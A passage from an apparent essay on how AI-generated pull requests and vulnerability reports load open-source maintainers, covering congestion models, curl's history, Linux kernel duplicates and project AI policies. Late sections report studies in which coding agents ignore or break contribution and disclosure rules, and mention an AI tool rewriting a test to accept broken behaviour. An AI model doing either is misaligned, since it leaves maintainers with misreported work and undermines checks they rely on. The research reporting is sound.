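If the time needed to submit a change falls from four hours to two, the project benefits, because contributors start sending changes worth reviewing that they would otherwise have held back. The two thresholds meet at c = 2, and submissions that take more time to review than they are worth arrive only below that point.

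What happens next depends on whether maintainers can tell good changes from bad ones before reviewing them. Suppose they can't, and they have 20 hours a week for reviews. Suppose also that contributors send 20 careful changes a week, each with a 40% chance of being good, and 180 careless ones, each with a 6% chance.

| Each week | Submitting costs 4 hours | Submitting costs 0.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
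| Careful changes submitted | 20 | 20 |
| Careless changes submitted | 0 | 180 |
| Changes reviewed | 20 | 20, of which 18 careless on average |
| Changes merged | 8 | 1.88 |
| Value of the merged changes | 80 hours | 18.8 hours |

Maintainers review only one submission in ten once the careless changes arrive. Each careless change then has a 0.006 chance of being reviewed and merged, which still exceeds 0.005, so operators keep sending them. Maintainers spend 20 hours to gain 18.8, although the queue still contains the same 20 careful changes.

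Maintainers would do better to review less. Some careless operators would then give up, and the average quality of the queue would recover a little. If everyone adjusts, the project ends up with about 170 submissions a week, of which maintainers review 14 and merge one or two. Each hour of reviewing now produces exactly an hour's worth of value, so the project has lost its earlier net gain of 60 hours a week.

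The outcome is worse if careful contributors still write their changes by hand. Each change takes them four hours, which is worthwhile only if maintainers review at least half of all submissions, and maintainers now review one in twelve. Once the careful contributors leave, only changes with p = 0.06 remain, and reviewing them is not worth the maintainers' time.

Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, worked out a general version of this problem for junk mail and telemarketing. They treated the receiver's attention as common property and assumed that the receiver examines messages at random. If n is the volume of messages sent, φ the volume examined and γ the cost of sending one, senders join in until

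(φ/n) π(n) = γ

Here π(n) is what the least profitable active sender earns if the receiver examines the message. The left side is that payoff times the chance that the receiver examines it. A lower γ brings in senders who gain less from an examined message. If their messages are also worth less to the receiver, average quality falls and the receiver examines fewer. A small tax on sending then leads the receiver to examine more messages, even though fewer arrive. When sending is so expensive that the receiver examines everything, a small subsidy is better, which matches the case where c is above two hours.

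In practice, maintainers do sort contributions. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 82.4% of respondents gave weight to a professional response to first feedback, and 81.2% to evidence of testing. Only 23.4% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile. Maintainers rely on signals that are still hard to produce without understanding the change. Asking for an explanation also makes submitting harder, mainly for people who don't have one, so in the model it would deter careless changes first.

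Software can do some of the sorting too. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that used simple features such as file types and patch size to predict which of 33,707 agent pull requests would need a lot of review. The fifth that it ranked highest contained 69% of the demanding ones. Such predictions help maintainers plan their time, but the amount of review a change needs doesn't show how valuable it is. The same features would probably be worse at finding slop, because slop is ordinary in size.

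### Congestion or depletion

Economists distinguish between depleting a shared resource and congesting it. An overgrazed pasture is depleted, so it grows less grass the following year. A congested road carries as many cars the day after a traffic jam as before. Review time is more like the road, because maintainers who waste 20 hours on slop this week still have 20 hours next week. The fishing lake in GovSim could be depleted, whereas the scientists' agents in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues were only competing for one night's computing budget.

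Hardin used the word "commons" both for resources that overuse destroys and for resources that it only makes scarcer. *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay, describes a Massachusetts town that covered its parking meters with plastic bags at Christmas. Free parking made the already scarce spaces harder to find but did not destroy any of them.

If the flood only causes congestion, the harm should end when the slop stops. Curl's experience partly supports this. The false reports stopped, and Stenberg was still there to read the better ones that followed. But curl is a single project with an unusually persistent maintainer, and it had to give up its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws.

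Congestion turns into depletion when overloaded maintainers leave. Suppose five people supply the 20 review hours in the model and 200 submissions arrive each week, or 40 per person. If one person leaves, the other four face 50 each, which makes the next departure more likely. New maintainers would have to come from the contributors, and the careful ones may already have left. Robles and German cite earlier research that lists overload among the reasons projects fail, but this kind of depletion is unproven because nobody has measured how many maintainers have left because of AI submissions.

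The code itself could also suffer lasting damage, because defects that pass review stay in a project after the queue has cleared. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, implies that reviewers let more work through unchecked as their time becomes scarcer. Baltes and colleagues give examples of what may get through, such as a test that an AI tool has rewritten to accept broken behaviour. However, the data on popular projects do not suggest that such lapses were common in 2025. Merge rates fell that year, so maintainers seem to have responded to the pressure mostly by rejecting more contributions.

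### A pasture with a gate

Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who could not keep one another out, maintainers can refuse any pull request or stop accepting them from outsiders. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting outside pull requests, calling this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". In June 2026, GitHub began to let projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Maintainers have good reason to use such controls because they also suffer from the congestion in their projects.

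Access to historical commons was also restricted. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, points out that English villagers held specific rights to graze animals or gather firewood, under rules that could be quite sophisticated. These commons ended because landowners turned them into private property, a process known as enclosure, and not because of overuse. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented shared resources that communities had kept in good condition through their own rules. Baltes and colleagues base their proposals on her work, so they do not regard ruin as inevitable either.

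This objection rules out the inevitability in Hardin's argument, but not the pressure on reviewers. A project that refuses all outside contributions loses the careful changes along with the careless ones. A project that admits only some contributors needs someone to choose them, which takes up some of the reviewing time the restriction was meant to save. Refusing security reports is especially risky, because it may leave a real flaw in software that many people use.

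### Useful contributions

Beyond a certain point, every extra cow harms the pasture, but a good pull request benefits everyone who uses the software, whether or not an AI system wrote it. Williams, who is otherwise hostile to the AI industry's use of shared knowledge, describes merging as the step that makes it possible for a loose group of volunteers to build something like Linux. Rejecting all AI contributions would lose some of this benefit.

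In the illustrative model, reviewing a careful change brings a net gain of 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 hours, and reviewing a careless one a net loss of 0.4 hours. One careful change therefore makes up for seven careless ones, but the project in the table receives nine careless changes for each careful one, so it loses time overall. If better tools improved the mix slightly, reviewing would bring a net gain again, even without sorting.

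Even a useful contribution takes up time, and its value depends on what has already arrived. The first report of a kernel bug may be worth a great deal and the fifth nothing, even if all five are correct. Baltes and colleagues note that accurate AI-assisted reports to curl in October 2026 were often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Stenberg does not call these reports slop, since they identify real problems. A queue can therefore be congested even when everything in it is accurate, so the commons argument does not depend on AI output being bad.

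### The shortage before AI

Maintainers were already short of time before coding agents became common. Nadia Eghbal described the problem in the 2020 book *Working in Public*, which *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020) quotes at length. Eghbal had set out to study the lack of money in open source, but came to think that many projects had too many contributors, or the wrong kind. Some were students who wanted a well-known project on their CVs. GitHub made it easy for them to ask for a maintainer's attention, and the way it displays contributions gave them a reason to.

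Eghbal distinguished code from the attention of its maintainers. Anyone can copy code without leaving less for others, so copying does not deplete it. Maintainers' attention is limited, and each submission uses some of it. Eghbal called a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it burdens the maintainers more than the contribution benefits them. *Making is Show Business now* (2020) called this an "upside-down" tragedy of the commons, because the danger comes from people trying to give something to the project.

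The earlier shortage strengthens the commons argument, because Eghbal described the same mechanism before AI tools could have caused it. In the model, GitHub had already lowered c, and agents lowered it much further. The shortage is a better objection to blaming AI for the whole burden, because popular projects would still have more users than their maintainers could answer if every agent disappeared.

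### The comparison with spam

Email spam also became a problem because messages took little effort to send and more to read. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in losses to other people for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio was probably higher because the losses were counted only in the United States.

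A rough calculation suggests that slop is less wasteful than this. Maintainers merged about one in 162 of the flagged pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues. If each took an hour to handle and a merge was worth 20 hours to the submitter, as in the illustrative model, maintainers lost about eight hours for every hour submitters gained. At ten minutes each, the ratio is close to one to one. Even at an hour each, it would reach a hundred to one only if a merge were worth less than two hours to the submitter. The calculation leaves out other rewards, such as a busier GitHub profile, and covers only submissions that maintainers disliked enough to label.

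Spammers also have different motives from most contributors. They do not care whether the recipient benefits, and they developed spam into a specialised industry with networks of hijacked computers. Many people who send slop seem to believe that they are helping. For the same reason, Afroz and colleagues' name for the flood, "AI-DDoS", is a little misleading. It comes from the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker uses many machines to overwhelm a server on purpose. The effect on a reviewer may be similar, but a well-meaning contributor, unlike an attacker, can change their mind after a polite explanation.

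Economists who study spam have mostly proposed making it more expensive to send. Anderson and de Palma mention Bill Gates's suggestion of a penny of postage per email, and a deposit that the sender gets back if the recipient likes the message. *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) explains that this can work because a higher cost shifts screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. An agent's operator who could test a change in ten minutes has little reason to do so while submitting it is free.

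A quota can have the same effect without money. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that if academic journals let authors submit only a few papers, authors will choose their best ones, so editors need not judge quality first or detect AI. GitHub's limit on open pull requests works similarly. It should restrain an agent that sends dozens, but it does nothing about the many people who each send only one. Rao and Reiley also warn that people who design anti-spam measures tend to underestimate how well spammers adapt. Operators could get around a quota if they can open new accounts.

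### Too little contact with users

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trouble to users losing contact with maintainers, whereas the commons argument attributes it to too many people approaching them. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing which open-source packages to use. The person may never learn which packages the agent chose, and so never reads their documentation, reports a bug or hears about a paid version. Maintainers who depend on their users' attention lose income or reputation even as more people use their code.

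Koren and colleagues built an economic model with two opposing effects. AI makes it cheaper to write new packages, which encourages developers to share more of them. It also reduces what developers get back. If v is the share of users who reach a package through AI, and only direct users bring any reward, the reward per user is

π = π₀(1 − v)

where π₀ is the reward before AI. In this model, the number of shared packages falls in the same proportion. With v at 70%, both drop by 70%.

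Cheaper development makes up for very little of this. To keep as many developers creating packages as before, the reward must satisfy

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^ω

The exponent ω depends on how much existing software developers use to make new software, and on how easily users switch between packages and between AI and direct use. Koren and colleagues estimate it at about 0.1. At v = 70%, the right side is roughly 0.89, so developers can lose at most about 11% of their reward per user, but in the model they lose 70%. To close the gap, each person who uses packages through AI would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or at least 84% of income would have to come from sources that do not depend on usage, such as grants.

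Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing websites, fits the account well. Its creator said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while downloads kept rising. The general forecast is less certain. Koren and colleagues took one of their key values from a study of video games because no estimate existed for open source. The 70% drop also depends on the assumption that all rewards come from direct users, but companies employ many maintainers, and others work on a project because they need it themselves. The same model predicts more and better software in the short run, when AI is helping developers and users still visit projects directly.

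Both accounts can be true of the same project. Someone who lets an agent choose a package may skip its documentation, never learn about the paid version, and then have the agent send a pull request. The maintainer loses the documentation visits that led to sales and has more pull requests to review.

The two accounts call for different remedies. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. The payments could replace lost income at a project like Tailwind, and some of the money could pay for reviewers. But the scheme would not make anyone test a change before submitting it, and it would give operators a new reason to get their own packages onto popular lists.

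## Does the burden fall as AI gets better?

As AI gets better at writing sound code and finding real bugs, maintainers have less slop to throw away, but their total work doesn't necessarily fall. The fullest record so far comes from curl. In about a year, its security team went from sorting invented reports to sorting mostly accurate ones, and it ended up with more work than before.

### Curl before and after the slop

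Curl had run its bug bounty since 2019 through HackerOne, a website that collects security reports for companies and software projects. By July 2025 the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, but Stenberg was already considering ending it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between 30 minutes and three hours each. A false report could waste 1.5 to 12 hours of work, and some members may have had only three hours a week for curl.

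The curl team first tried to deter bad reports. In May 2025 it began asking all reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent slop, as Willison recorded. Bans achieved little because people could open a new account the following week. Stenberg also considered charging a fee, refundable for good reports, but he thought this hostile for an open project and had no way to collect the money. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

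The curl team left HackerOne at the same time and tried GitHub's system for confidential reports. GitHub emailed the full text of each report, and the team could not publish rejected reports or label them as slop. After a month, curl went back to HackerOne without the bounty. Stenberg explained the move in *curl security moves again* (2026).

Reports to curl dropped sharply in February and picked up again in March, but most were now good. By late April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, the volume had doubled again, nearly every report showed signs of AI, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who only wanted a payout. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and git, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The end of curl's bounty cannot explain the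 trend at Firefox, so better tools probably account for much of the improvement.

The workload still rose. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, twice that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. At that rate, the team received 200 reports for every 100 in 2025. If 5% of the 2025 reports and 15% of the 2026 reports were real vulnerabilities, the team had 30 to fix instead of 5, and 170 reports to turn down instead of 95, an increase of almost 80% in reports without a vulnerability even though their share fell.

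Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days and returned to work they enjoyed, and that no emergency came up. No company using curl signed up for paid support during the break, although paying customers could still get help. Much of the work on reports could apparently wait, at least for a month.

In October the curl team received about ten new reports a day for a time, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that reporters should send all but the most serious flaws to curl's public issue tracker, where other people could help assess them. The key maintainers were all overloaded, and the change was part of a "survival strategy". Two days later, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop reports had been "practically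 gone" since spring and that a high volume of good reports was a "much harder" challenge.

### A batch that curl had asked for

OSS Scanner is a free Anthropic service that uses Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source projects. It sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Curl joined at the end of October, after an Anthropic employee used the scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. On 5 November the team received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 rated low and one medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on the 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

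| Verdict | Findings | Work left after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | Fix it, find out when it entered the code, write a public advisory, and add the fix to older versions |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | Fix it |
| Not a bug | 3 | None |
| Wrong | 1 | None, but the suggested patch would have created the flaw that the report described |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem. The batch took so much time largely because it was accurate. A maintainer can close an invented report by showing that the function it mentions does not exist, but a correct report leads to a fix. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and then write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs were still open.

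The scanner's labels added to the work because a possible vulnerability takes priority over other tasks, while most bugs can wait. Of the 45 findings it classed as vulnerabilities, 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% in the reports curl had received earlier in the year. In September, the security company Aisle had sent curl a list of 160 bugs and stated that none was a vulnerability. According to Stenberg's letter of 25 September 2026, the maintainers picked from that list in any order, with no deadline. Nobody had to drop other work for it, although it was more than three times as long as the scanner's list.

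The curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities either. Each real one is supposed to get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which companies use to check their software for known flaws. If the team refuses to register one, the reporter can appeal and another body will register it.

Nobody recorded how long the batch took. At the 2025 rate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, assessing all 45 reports would take between 68 and 540 hours. The maintainers reached a first verdict on all of them in less than two weeks while also handling other reports, so the lower end is more plausible. Even 68 hours is more than a week and a half of full-time work for one person, not counting time spent on fixes.

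Searching for flaws is far cheaper than checking the results. In the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quoted an example from the security firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the scanner kept sending such trivial findings. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, all rated low. According to Stenberg's letter of 5 December 2026, the team put them off until after the next release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce.

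### What curl's users gain

Stenberg reports that the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. The bounty had taken six years to turn up the same number, although the bounty count leaves out flaws the team learned of in other ways. Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, including on phones, cars, televisions and servers, so each fix can protect many people. The flaws were there before anyone found them, and attackers can use the same AI tools to look for them.

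The flaw that led curl to join OSS Scanner was the first the team had rated high severity since 2023. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on that person's computer. A crash was more likely, because running code required many conditions to be met, but the team still brought its next release forward by two weeks.

Most of the others were minor. Many depend on sequences of commands or combinations of options that hardly anyone would use, and Stenberg doubts that announcing them protects any users. The average finding therefore seems to be getting less useful, while the team still has to assess and document each one. In response, the curl project has raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

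The work is easier when the people who find flaws also help fix them. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Its employees also wrote several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg had only praise for this arrangement, which suggests that the curl team objects less to AI-found flaws than to receiving them without help.

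AI has also brought curl new volunteers. More people had code merged in 2026 than in any earlier year, over 200 by 21 November. Of the 14 who had made ten or more changes that year, five were newcomers, according to Stenberg's letter of that date. Stenberg thinks AI tools gave many of them the help and confidence to start, and that the public list of minor flaws gave them something to work on. For now Stenberg has to spend extra time reviewing the newcomers' work, but some of them may become reviewers.

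### The same bug from many people

The Linux kernel's security team went through a similar change. In 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted about one report a week that AI had made up and called this "not bad overall", according to *Quote of the week* (2025) from the news site LWN. By May 2026 the problem was the duplicate reports that Torvalds complained about. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* describes people on the security list spending their time forwarding reports to the right maintainer or replying that the bug was already known. According to new kernel documentation, bugs found with AI tended to reach the team from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Torvalds likes AI tools, according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), so hostility to AI does not explain his complaint.

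Human researchers also report the same bug twice, but they look in different places and notice different things. People who run the same model on the same code are largely repeating one search. A formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that m people each run a tool, and that each run has a chance q of finding a given bug. If the runs are independent, the average number of reports for each bug that anybody finds is

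mq / (1 − (1 − q)^m)

With ten people and q = 0.05, each discovered bug is reported about 1.25 times on average. If a better tool raises q to 0.8, each is reported about eight times. Runs of the same model are also unlikely to be independent, because a bug that is easy for one run is usually easy for the next. In the extreme case, all ten runs find the same 5% of the bugs, so every discovered bug is reported ten times even though each run is no more capable than in the first example.

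The checks that catch slop miss duplicate reports, because these can be accurate, well tested and clearly written. On a private list, the sender cannot find out that others have already reported the same bug, so banning the sender or requiring a better model would not help.

Publishing the reports might reduce the burden. The kernel project began sending AI-found bugs through public channels, and Torvalds called handling them on a private list "a waste of time for everybody involved", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Curl's October 2026 policy has a similar effect for minor flaws, since reporters can search the tracker before filing. Attackers can read public reports, but secrecy offers less protection when anyone with the same tool can find the same bug.

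If people used a wider range of tools, they would send fewer duplicate reports but probably find more bugs for maintainers to deal with. In late August, Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security had both stopped finding anything new in curl. The next day Stenberg had 29 reports from Aisle's system, six of which became registered vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for Aisle and has an interest in the comparison, but curl did receive the reports.

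### Better patches at SwiftTerm

Better models have helped some maintainers. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for adding text terminals to apps. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. Early AI patches hid symptoms without fixing the cause. In one case, someone had set an agent to fix every open issue in a private copy of the project, and none of the results was worth merging. Over the past year, most patches have been "in the right ballpark", and people who once sent only a bug report now send a detailed change with it.

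Before reading a patch closely, de Icaza has both Claude and ChatGPT review it. They find design faults and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. De Icaza then tells the contributor what to improve, or finishes the work if the contributor has disappeared. Some contributors still paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever comes out, which can be infuriating even when it happens only occasionally.

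This is one maintainer's impression, without counts of patches merged or hours spent, but it plausibly explains how quality can reduce work. SwiftTerm also has advantages that curl lacks. De Icaza believes that each pull request comes from a user who ran into a real problem, whereas many of the bugs that AI scanners find in curl have never affected anybody. A new terminal feature can also wait until the weekend, unlike a possible security flaw. De Icaza calls reviewing this carefully a "structural challenge" for projects where a few people are already stretched thin.

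### Will the bugs run out?

Better models have solved the problem of invented security reports at curl and may be doing the same for bad patches at SwiftTerm, but they have not reduced the total work at curl. A more hopeful argument is that the burden is temporary because old code contains a limited number of bugs, so reports should become rare once AI tools have found them all and maintainers have fixed them. Stenberg also predicts in his slides that the wave will probably slow eventually, but only after growing further.

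The argument is probably right about serious flaws, because curl has few of them and many people are looking for them. It is weaker for minor flaws, because curl's options can be combined in almost unlimited ways and the maintainers merge about ten changes a day, any of which may add a bug. When curl announces a fix, people also use AI to check it for omissions and to look for similar mistakes nearby. The quiet spell in August ended as soon as somebody tried a different tool. Curl's future workload may therefore depend as much on which minor flaws its maintainers are willing to dismiss as on how many flaws remain.

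### Does review time have to grow with volume?

Baltes and colleagues argue that total review time will grow with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check or approve any part of each one. In symbols, the total is

T = N × h

where N is the number of contributions and h is the average time that people spend on each. If h stays the same, T must rise with N. But AI can also help with reviewing. If h falls faster than N rises, maintainers will spend less time in total even though they still approve every change.

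A 40% cut in reviewing time, roughly what maintainers who use AI estimated in the Linux Foundation survey, would offset a rise in volume of up to two thirds. Curl's reports had doubled in a year, so with the same cut the team would still have 20% more work than a year earlier. To get back to the workload of 2024, when there were a quarter to a fifth as many reports, it would have to cut the time per report by 75% to 80%. That may become possible, but according to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days, and higher-quality ones take longer.

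AI-assisted review is still the best reply to Baltes and colleagues, because de Icaza already works this way and reviewing tools improve along with the tools that write code. Curl also uses AI review bots, although its maintainers still approve every change themselves. Contributors could run the same reviews before submitting, which would move some of the work back to them.

Baltes and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer can raise false alarms, which a person then has to check, and can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Using models from two companies, as de Icaza does, should reduce the shared blind spots. Baltes and colleagues recommend using AI for tasks whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or testing whether a patch does what its author claims. They would let a tool close reports on its own only after a project has measured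 how often the tool makes mistakes. Grouping duplicate reports might have prevented a good deal of forwarding on the kernel's security list.

Curl's November batch gives a rough idea of what those mistakes might be. Of the scanner's vulnerability reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Without human checks, curl would have announced 40 vulnerabilities that its team rejected, and it might have merged a patch that made the program less safe. A second AI system that knew curl's standards might have caught most of these errors. Human reporters also overrate their findings.

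Maintainers could keep their workload from growing with the number of contributions by letting AI approve some kinds of change without them, starting with those where a mistake would do little harm. Some projects have instead replaced outside code with work by their own agents, but somebody still has to check that work or decide to trust it.

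## Do agents and their operators follow project rules?

Maintainers used to judge a stranger's contribution partly by the effort behind it. Anyone who had studied the code, written a fix and tested it had spent some hours on the work, and in return, maintainers gave it their attention even when the fix was poor. Very few projects wrote this understanding down. Now that an agent can do the work, projects are writing rules to replace it, but the rules help only if agents and their operators follow them.

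### Effort as a signal

According to Robles and German, maintainers could infer from a newcomer's effort that the change was probably worth reading and that the newcomer cared enough about the project to be worth teaching. That commitment mattered because many first contributions are not worth the time they take to review.

The earlier illustrative model can show this with one more term. There, a review paid off when the chance of a merge (p) times the value of the change (V) exceeded the cost of the review (r). If the project may also gain a lasting contributor, a review pays off when

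pV + sW > r

where s is the chance that the newcomer stays and W is what a lasting contributor is worth. Suppose that a weak first patch has a 5% chance of a merge worth 10 hours. It brings half an hour on average, but the review takes an hour. If one newcomer in 50 stays and is worth 100 hours, the patch brings another two hours on average and deserves its review. If an agent wrote it for someone with no interest in the project, s is close to zero and the maintainer loses half an hour.

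Zig, a programming language project, bans AI contributions largely because, its developers argue, reviewing AI-assisted work does "nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors". Ghostty, a terminal program, allows AI contributions, but its developers complain that agents have removed "the natural effort-based backpressure" on careless submissions.

The signals maintainers get during review have weakened too. A maintainer could once ask why a contributor had chosen an approach and tell from the answer whether they understood the code. An operator can now have the agent write that answer, along with the description, the tests and the revised patch.

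### The written rules

Most popular projects still have no AI policy. Hora and Robbes found policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. A larger follow-up by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* found them in 245 of 2,000, again about 12%. Of 92 separate AI policy files in the top 10,000 repositories, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

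Other researchers looked for variety instead of a representative sample. *To Ban or not to Ban?* covers 67 projects and organisations. A search of the 800 most-starred repositories found 37, and links from those led to the other 30. Robles and German combined the 118 policies from Hora and Robbes with a volunteer-maintained list of 106 and removed duplicates, leaving 209.

| Study | Policies | Against AI | In between | More open to AI |
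|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Ban or not to Ban?* | 67 | 21% exclude it | 60% accept it under AI-specific rules | 19% apply their ordinary quality rules |
| Hora and Robbes | 118 | 22% discourage it | 27% permit it | 51% welcome it |
| Robles and German | 209 | 20% prohibit it | 16% regulate it | 64% permit it or take no clear position |
| Hora and colleagues | 281, including 36 well-known projects and organisations | 15% forbid it in code | 76% permit it in code | 7% encourage it in code |

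The samples overlap and the categories differ, so the table's four measurements are not independent. Still, opponents of AI make up 15% to 22% in every study. The share is larger on the volunteers' list, where 36% of projects prohibit AI, perhaps because outright bans attract attention.

Projects that allow AI usually set conditions. Hora and colleagues found that 67% of policies require human steps such as reviewing, testing and understanding the change, and 49% require contributors to disclose AI use. In Robles and German's sample, 42 projects prohibit AI. Of these, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, 33 cite code quality and 24 cite copyright. Eight object on ethical grounds, such as energy use or the treatment of workers who label training data. If models improve, maintainers worried about quality might change their minds, but those with ethical objections probably won't.

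The details of projects' AI policies vary a great deal. Ghostty requires that "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed", while ClickHouse, a database, tells contributors that "You don't have to disclose your usage of AI". LLVM permits AI tools except on issues labelled "good first issue", because these are meant as "learning opportunities for new contributors". NumPy and SciPy, two scientific libraries, accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can test code, but they can't tell that a reported bug is imaginary until someone has tried to reproduce it.

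Projects that agree on disclosing AI use still differ on the form, so an agent that signs its work the same way everywhere will break some project's rule. Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the AI tool. RustPython forbids that line and asks for "Assisted-by" instead. Requests, a Python library, tells contributors to delete any line that credits an AI as co-author.

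### Disclosure in flagged pull requests

The best field data on compliance come from pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop. Raskin and colleagues could still read 1,779 of them and found that 13.9% disclosed AI use from the start, 1.6% disclosed it after a maintainer asked, and the rest never did. They do not report how many contributors maintainers asked.

Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, more than any other reason they gave. Transformers and Click accounted for 51 of those cases. Maintainers cited other contribution rules in 88 cases and bots did so in 79, mostly because the description did not follow the project's template.

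Some contributors could not disclose AI use without admitting that they had broken a project rule. Click's maintainers rejected work because the project did not allow generative AI, and Transformers' maintainers rejected AI-assisted work from a first-time contributor.

It would be wrong to conclude that only about 15% of people who use AI disclose it, because the sample contains only pull requests that maintainers disliked enough to flag. Let d be the true share of AI-assisted pull requests that disclose AI use. Let a be the share of the disclosed ones that maintainers flag, and b the share of the undisclosed ones. The share of flagged pull requests with a disclosure is then

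da / (da + (1 − d)b)

The share of flagged pull requests that contain a disclosure can differ widely from the share of all AI-assisted pull requests that do. If 600 of 1,000 AI-assisted pull requests contain a disclosure, and maintainers flag 2% of those and 20% of the other 400, they flag 12 and 80. Disclosures then appear in 13% of the flagged pull requests, although the true rate is 60%. If only 50 contain a disclosure, and disclosure makes maintainers suspicious, they might flag 30% of those and 10% of the other 950, or 15 and 95. The share among flagged pull requests is then about 14%, although the true rate is 5%. The observed figure is consistent with either true rate.

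Some of the 76 projects may not have required disclosure, and good AI-assisted work that nobody disclosed could pass as human work and be missing from the data. Estimating a general rate of compliance would require a random sample of pull requests to projects with a disclosure rule and a reliable method for identifying which ones involved AI. No such method exists for agents that leave no trace.

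### Rules that agents never open

In experiments, researchers know that an agent did the work and can read its logs. They may therefore be able to tell whether a disclosure is missing because the agent never read the rule, because it read the rule and broke it anyway, or because the operator overrode it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 real bugs from 49 projects with AI rules. For each bug, the agent received the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, including its rules, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. Each task involved one kind of rule: a ban on AI contributions, or a requirement to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a step to a person.

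The agents almost never looked for the rules. They opened the relevant file in 12 of 347 runs, excluding tasks where their software loaded the rule automatically. They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file. Agents therefore sometimes complied by accident. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, ran the required checks in 92% of runs, apparently because it tends to run tests anyway.

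Agents often don't look up a project's rules even when told to. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check, such as SymPy's limit of 71 characters for the first line of a commit message. They then gave agents 500 bug-fixing tasks, told them where the rules were, and asked them to read the rules before starting. The agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied, often in patches that fixed the bug correctly.

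At awesome-mcp-servers, by contrast, at least half of one day's pull requests showed signs that an agent had read the contribution guide. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent has to find out what an entry should look like before adding one to a list, but it can fix a bug without opening the guide.

Projects could put their rules where agents will see them. Many tools automatically load a file of agent instructions, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of a session. Hora and colleagues found such files in 775 of the 2,000 projects they studied but identified an AI policy for contributors in only 34. They checked only files containing the word "policy", so the true number may be higher.

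### Rules that agents see and break

Yang and colleagues repeated their tasks with the exact rule copied into the automatically loaded file. In a separate test, they sent an agent that had broken a rule one message naming the rule and asking it to correct its work. The ranges below run from the least to the most compliant of the four agents.

| Rule | No help | Rule in the loaded file | After one corrective message |
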